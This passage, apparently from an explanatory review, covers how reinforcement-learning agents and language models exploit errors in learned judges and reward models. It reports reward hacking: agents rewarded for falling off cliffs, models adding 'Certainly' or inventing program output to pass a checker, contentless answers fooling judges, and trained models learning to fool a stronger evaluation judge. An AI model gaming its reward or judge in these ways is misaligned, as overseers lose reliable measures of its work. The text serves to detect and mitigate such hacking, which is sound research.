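A judge's errors usually aren't random. Jev, for example, overrates commands that repeat the words of the task, and an agent can easily produce more of those.

### Vision-language rewards in 2024

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* that wrong approvals were the main reason rewards from vision-language models often failed. Their reward came from CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors. The reward was higher when the vector for the agent's behaviour more closely matched the vector for an instruction, such as "climb down the middle ladder".

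In Crafter, a survival game, 98% of the reward model's approvals on recorded test cases were correct. Yet agents trained with it scored 9.4 or 10.8, depending on the version, and agents trained without it scored 16.8. The reward model's errors may not explain the whole gap, because the model rewarded agents for following a fixed list of instructions that didn't cover what to do when a zombie attacks. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected rewards for falling off cliffs.

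Huang and colleagues replaced CLIP in Montezuma's Revenge with programs that read the agent's position directly, to study the errors separately. The agents in this table also got a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The last column is the area under the learning curve, which is higher when an agent learns faster.

| Reward for following instructions | Reached the exit | Learning speed |
|---|---|---|
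| None | 100% | 0.55 |
| For each subgoal, in the right order | 100% | 0.61 |
| Also a little for coming near a subgoal | 73.3% | 0.18 |
| For subgoals in any order | 16.7% | 0.05 |

The agents in the last row kept walking to the exit without the key that opens it. This is the same mistake as with the cold mug, because the agents are rewarded for the last part of the task before they have done the earlier part.

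The researchers treat the first row as a judge that rejects everything and conclude that wrong rejections are less harmful. But in that row, the exploration bonus was enough for agents to find the exit. When the bonus was removed, agents never reached the exit without subgoal rewards and always reached it with correct ones, so rejecting everything is harmless only if something else guides the agent.

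### Planted errors and natural ones

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the same claim in a more controlled experiment. They trained two small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using an otherwise perfect checker with one planted error at a time.

| Planted error | Result |
|---|---|
| Reject every answer written in English | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
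| Accept answers close to the right number | Accuracy stalls |
| Accept any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls |
| Accept any answer containing "python" | Accuracy collapses |

With the first error, the checker initially rejected nearly every correct answer, but the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then learned arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the perfect checker.

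The words "Certainly" and "python" had different effects because models used them in different kinds of answers. Models put "Certainly" in front of a mostly correct solution, but with "python" they wrote a program and then made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers containing a given pattern have under the perfect checker. Rewarding a pattern that was common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. If the conditional advantage was positive, accuracy usually stalled instead.

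Unlike the cold mug in the example above, rare patterns with a negative conditional advantage mostly faded. This is probably because the checker gave the same reward of 1 to right answers and to wrong answers it approved, so the wrong ones had no lead, whereas the cold mug had a lead of 0.20. When a judge approves both actions, a graded score can still rank the mistake higher, while a yes/no answer scores them equally.

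The checker's overall error rate did not reliably predict how much its errors would harm the models. When the researchers halved the range of wrong numbers that the checker accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer, the checker made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up worse.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found much less harm from wrong approvals that nobody had planted. Small models learned to write short programs and earned a reward for each one that passed its task's tests. One group trained with about three tests per task, which let some wrong programs through, and the other with about a hundred different ones. The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but on new tasks the two groups differed by only 0.20 points. The share of wrong approvals didn't grow over 400 training steps.

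Most of these wrong programs looked like honest attempts. All 55 in the largest category were different, so there was no single trick to learn. The models were small and the training was short, but the result fits Gupta and Joshi's conclusion that the damage depends more on whether the agent can find and reproduce a judge's errors than on how often the judge errs.

### Answers with no content

Model judges sometimes approve answers that have no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when one of their training runs collapsed. They then measured how often judges approved such answers to mathematics and general questions, even with the correct answer in the prompt. A general 7-billion-parameter model approved 12.6% of them, and a model ten times larger did worse, approving 66.8%. After training on 160,000 labelled answers, the smaller model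 approved 1.1%. Adding 20,000 cut-off solutions labelled as wrong reduced the rate to 0.1%, and the judge still agreed with people about as often.

Those tests used a fixed set of answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that retrained a judge on inputs that had fooled it and then used it as a reward. Wrong approvals during training fell from an average of 655 to 42, and there were no collapses, compared with eight under the original judge. But a new search still found inputs that the retrained judges wrongly approved 9% to 31% of the time. Retraining also requires the judge's weights, which the makers of Jev and OpenAI's decision model don't release. A retrained judge is also no longer zero-shot.

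### Signs during training

The clearest sign that an agent is exploiting the judge's errors is that the judge's average score rises while task success doesn't. Detecting this requires recording the raw scores, because methods like DM-PRM subtract the average, so their credits always sum to zero. This pattern is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove damage, since the rewards in Zhang's experiment were inflated without harming the models.

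Counting how often the agent takes each kind of action can give an earlier warning. When agents gamed the hand-written rule, they began to look around more often while their success rate was still rising. A sudden change in answer length is also suspicious. In the run that collapsed, Zhao and colleagues saw answers shrink to fewer than 30 tokens while the policy moved rapidly away from the original model.

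Agents that write free text may also start to address the judge, for example by announcing that a step succeeded. A program can test whether wording is inflating the scores by rephrasing the text and scoring it again. In one study covered in Gupta and Joshi's review, 43% of the reward a model had gained in training disappeared when researchers rephrased its answers.

These checks have to continue throughout training. When researchers planted eight biases in judges, models began to exploit six of them, but only after 68 to 478 steps.

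### Thresholds and caps

In the mug example, a threshold of 0.5 would give both the microwave and the cold mug a reward of 1. The mistake would no longer gain on the right action, which would rise to 97%. But the threshold would make matters worse if the right action scored below 0.5, because only the mistake would then earn a reward.

Huang and colleagues set their threshold so that 90% of correct examples would pass, and paid the reward only once for each instruction. They also subtracted p, the share of recent steps at which the model had approved that instruction:

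r = max(1 − p, 0) if the score passes, otherwise 0

An instruction approved at 30% of steps therefore gives a reward of 0.7. The table gives average scores for one of the two reward models. The games use different scales.

| Reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game's own reward only | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Threshold, paid once | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
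| Threshold, paid once, minus p | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Exploration bonus and full remedy | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In Minigrid, a game about visiting objects in order, the remedy tripled the score without the exploration bonus but added little with it. It helped most in Montezuma's Revenge when combined with the bonus. In Crafter, agents did better without any CLIP reward. Subtracting p made their performance worse because staying alive requires repeating actions such as drinking.

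The experiment introduced the threshold and the one-time reward together, so it doesn't show which helped more. The original CLIP reward already had a cap of 2 per instruction in each attempt, which was not enough on its own.

### Mixing in the true outcome

Suppose the agent in the mug example also gets a reward of 1 for finishing the task, which it does 70% of the time after going to the microwave and 40% of the time after putting the cold mug away. Adding this reward to the judge's score gives an average total of 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.30 for going to the microwave and 0.80 + 0.40 = 1.20 for putting the mug away, so the right action now earns more. Multiplying the judge's score by 0.3 changes the totals to 0.88 and 0.64, which widens the gap from 0.10 to 0.24. The task reward offers no protection when every attempt at a task fails, and most attempts do fail early in training.

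DM-PRM mixes Jev's scores with the outcome and works well, but Fan and colleagues didn't train an agent on the scores alone, so their results don't show how much the outcome contributed. The hand-written rule failed even though they combined it with the outcome in the same way, so mixing isn't sufficient.

If checking the outcome takes a lot of resources, a program can do it just part of the time. Egashira and colleagues switched to the perfect checker at regular intervals. Using it once every ten steps was enough to keep runs from stalling, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the models still produced the rewarded pattern and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

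### Fresh labels

The agent's actions change during training, so the designer should label new ones as training proceeds, especially those with high scores. If 5% of the high scores are wrong, a random sample of 60 of them has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong score.

The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task before training, and the tasks where the weak tests misjudged these samples were largely the ones where they later rewarded wrong programs (a rank correlation of 0.80). The tests' errors in that experiment did not shift during training. Gupta and Joshi review another experiment, in which a model trained on its own majority answers. Providing correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose them at random. Neither experiment involved an agent's actions.

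### A second judge

A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent judges, and that the studies they reviewed hadn't tested combined judges in training. Using the second judge only to check the trained model isn't safe either. In one study, models trained with a reasoning judge also learned to fool the stronger judge that the researchers used for evaluation.

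Asking the same judge several times is even less reliable. When Zhao and colleagues had each judge reason five times and took the majority vote, a 72-billion-parameter model's approval of answers without content fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but a 7-billion-parameter model's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

### Observations instead of claims

The last remedy is to give the judge only the agent's actions and the environment's responses, without the agent's claims about its own progress. Fan and colleagues built their logs this way, though they didn't compare them with logs that included the agent's reasoning.

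Some of the agent's text can still reach the judge. WebShop's search box accepts any words, and an agent can write a sentence where a command belongs. The program can replace every invalid command in the log with a fixed note, and a designer can check the search queries for text unrelated to shopping.
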